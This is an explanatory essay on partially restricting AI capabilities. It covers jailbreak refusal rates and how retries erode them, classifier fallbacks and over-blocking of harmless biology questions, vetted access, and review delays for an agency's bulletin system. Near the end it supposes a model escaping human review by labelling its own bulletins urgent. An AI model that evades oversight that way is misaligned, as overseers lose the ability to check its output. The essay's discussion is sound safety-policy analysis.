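OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model would become widely available, but only a small group of testers would have its most advanced cyber capabilities at first. A programme called Daybreak Blue would then give access to more people who defend computer systems. For everybody else, OpenAI relies on refusals trained into the model, classifiers outside it, and later investigation of suspicious use. Accounts that seem risky get refusals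 on a wider range of questions.

In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but someone who is refused can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers may block an answer that the model gives, but the ability to retry is still a good reason not to rely on the model's refusals alone.

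When general users send requests to Claude Fable 5, classifiers check each one, and Anthropic uses a weaker model as a fallback for some risky requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a request for offensive cyber techniques may go to Claude Opus 4.8, and one about risky biology to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it also released Claude Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

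Falling back to an older model is meant to keep helping honest users while giving attackers no more than that model would already have given them. But the older model can still do harm. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 40% and Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The fallback therefore removes about half of the measured ability, though Opus also has its own safeguards, which may block the request.

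A fallback also depends on how accurately the classifier identifies dangerous requests. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers sent routine questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines to a weaker model, according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August, but still describes the safeguards as intentionally broad and does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's question is harmless. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, so an honest user may pay for a mistaken block.

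Neither company can fully solve this by reading the request, because a hospital's security team and a criminal may ask the same question. Checking who is asking helps more. The Decoder reports that Anthropic plans to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards while keeping its cyber safeguards in place. This applies the principle of least privilege to people, since a biologist doesn't need help attacking computers. But this approach shuts out legitimate unvetted researchers, and a vetted person could still misuse the access.

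### Restrictions that never end

One objection to partial restrictions is that they tend to become permanent. A manager who lifts one may get the blame for the next mistake, while few people notice the benefits lost by keeping it. And once the agency turns off automatic posting, it gets no further evidence of how well automatic posting works.

The agency can get some of that evidence by recording what the system would have posted and comparing it with what staff approved. It should also set an expiry date. Under R-BED's rules, even a restricted system needs an authorisation that expires, after which it may not operate. Somebody then has to decide again to keep the restriction, and the withheld capability doesn't return automatically.

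Standing restrictions are different. The agency has no reason to give the bulletin system patients' names when the model improves.

### Work that moves elsewhere

Staff who find the approved system too limited may paste records into a chatbot on their own phones. If they prepare 100 of the 1,000 bulletins this way and publish them without review, and the chatbot has the same error rate as the approved system, the expected harm would be £100,000 from those 100 and £180,000 from the other 900, which get good review. The total of £280,000 is still far below the £1 million expected with no review, but it is 40% higher than the £200,000 the agency expects. Patients' records would also have gone to an outside company.

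Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability says that protection should be easy enough for people to apply routinely. This is a good argument for leaving people a reduced service that they will use. The fixed query program meets this standard fairly well, because staff can quickly get the totals they need without handling records that they might paste elsewhere. If use of the approved system falls while the number of bulletins stays the same, the agency should investigate.

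### Delay that causes harm

Review takes time, and a late warning can hurt people. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 bulletins are urgent, and a day's delay for review causes £50,000 of harm for each. The delays add £500,000 of harm a year. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the total harm is £700,000, which is still less than with automatic publication. If they catch 30%, the total is £1.2 million, so the restriction does more harm than good.

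The agency could publish the 10 urgent bulletins immediately and review the other 990. If mistakes are no more common or harmful in urgent bulletins than in the rest, the expected loss is £10,000 for the urgent ones and £198,000 for the others. Even if a mistake in an urgent bulletin cost ten times as much, publishing the urgent ones immediately would cost £100,000, compared with £500,000 if review delayed them. An on-call reviewer who could answer in 15 minutes might reduce the loss further.

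The model should not decide which bulletins are urgent, because it could then avoid review by labelling a bulletin urgent. A duty officer could decide, or the query program could apply a fixed rule, such as treating a bulletin as urgent when admissions double within a week. If the count behind that rule were wrong, the mistake would go straight to the public, so the agency would need to check the count against a second source before letting a bulletin skip review.
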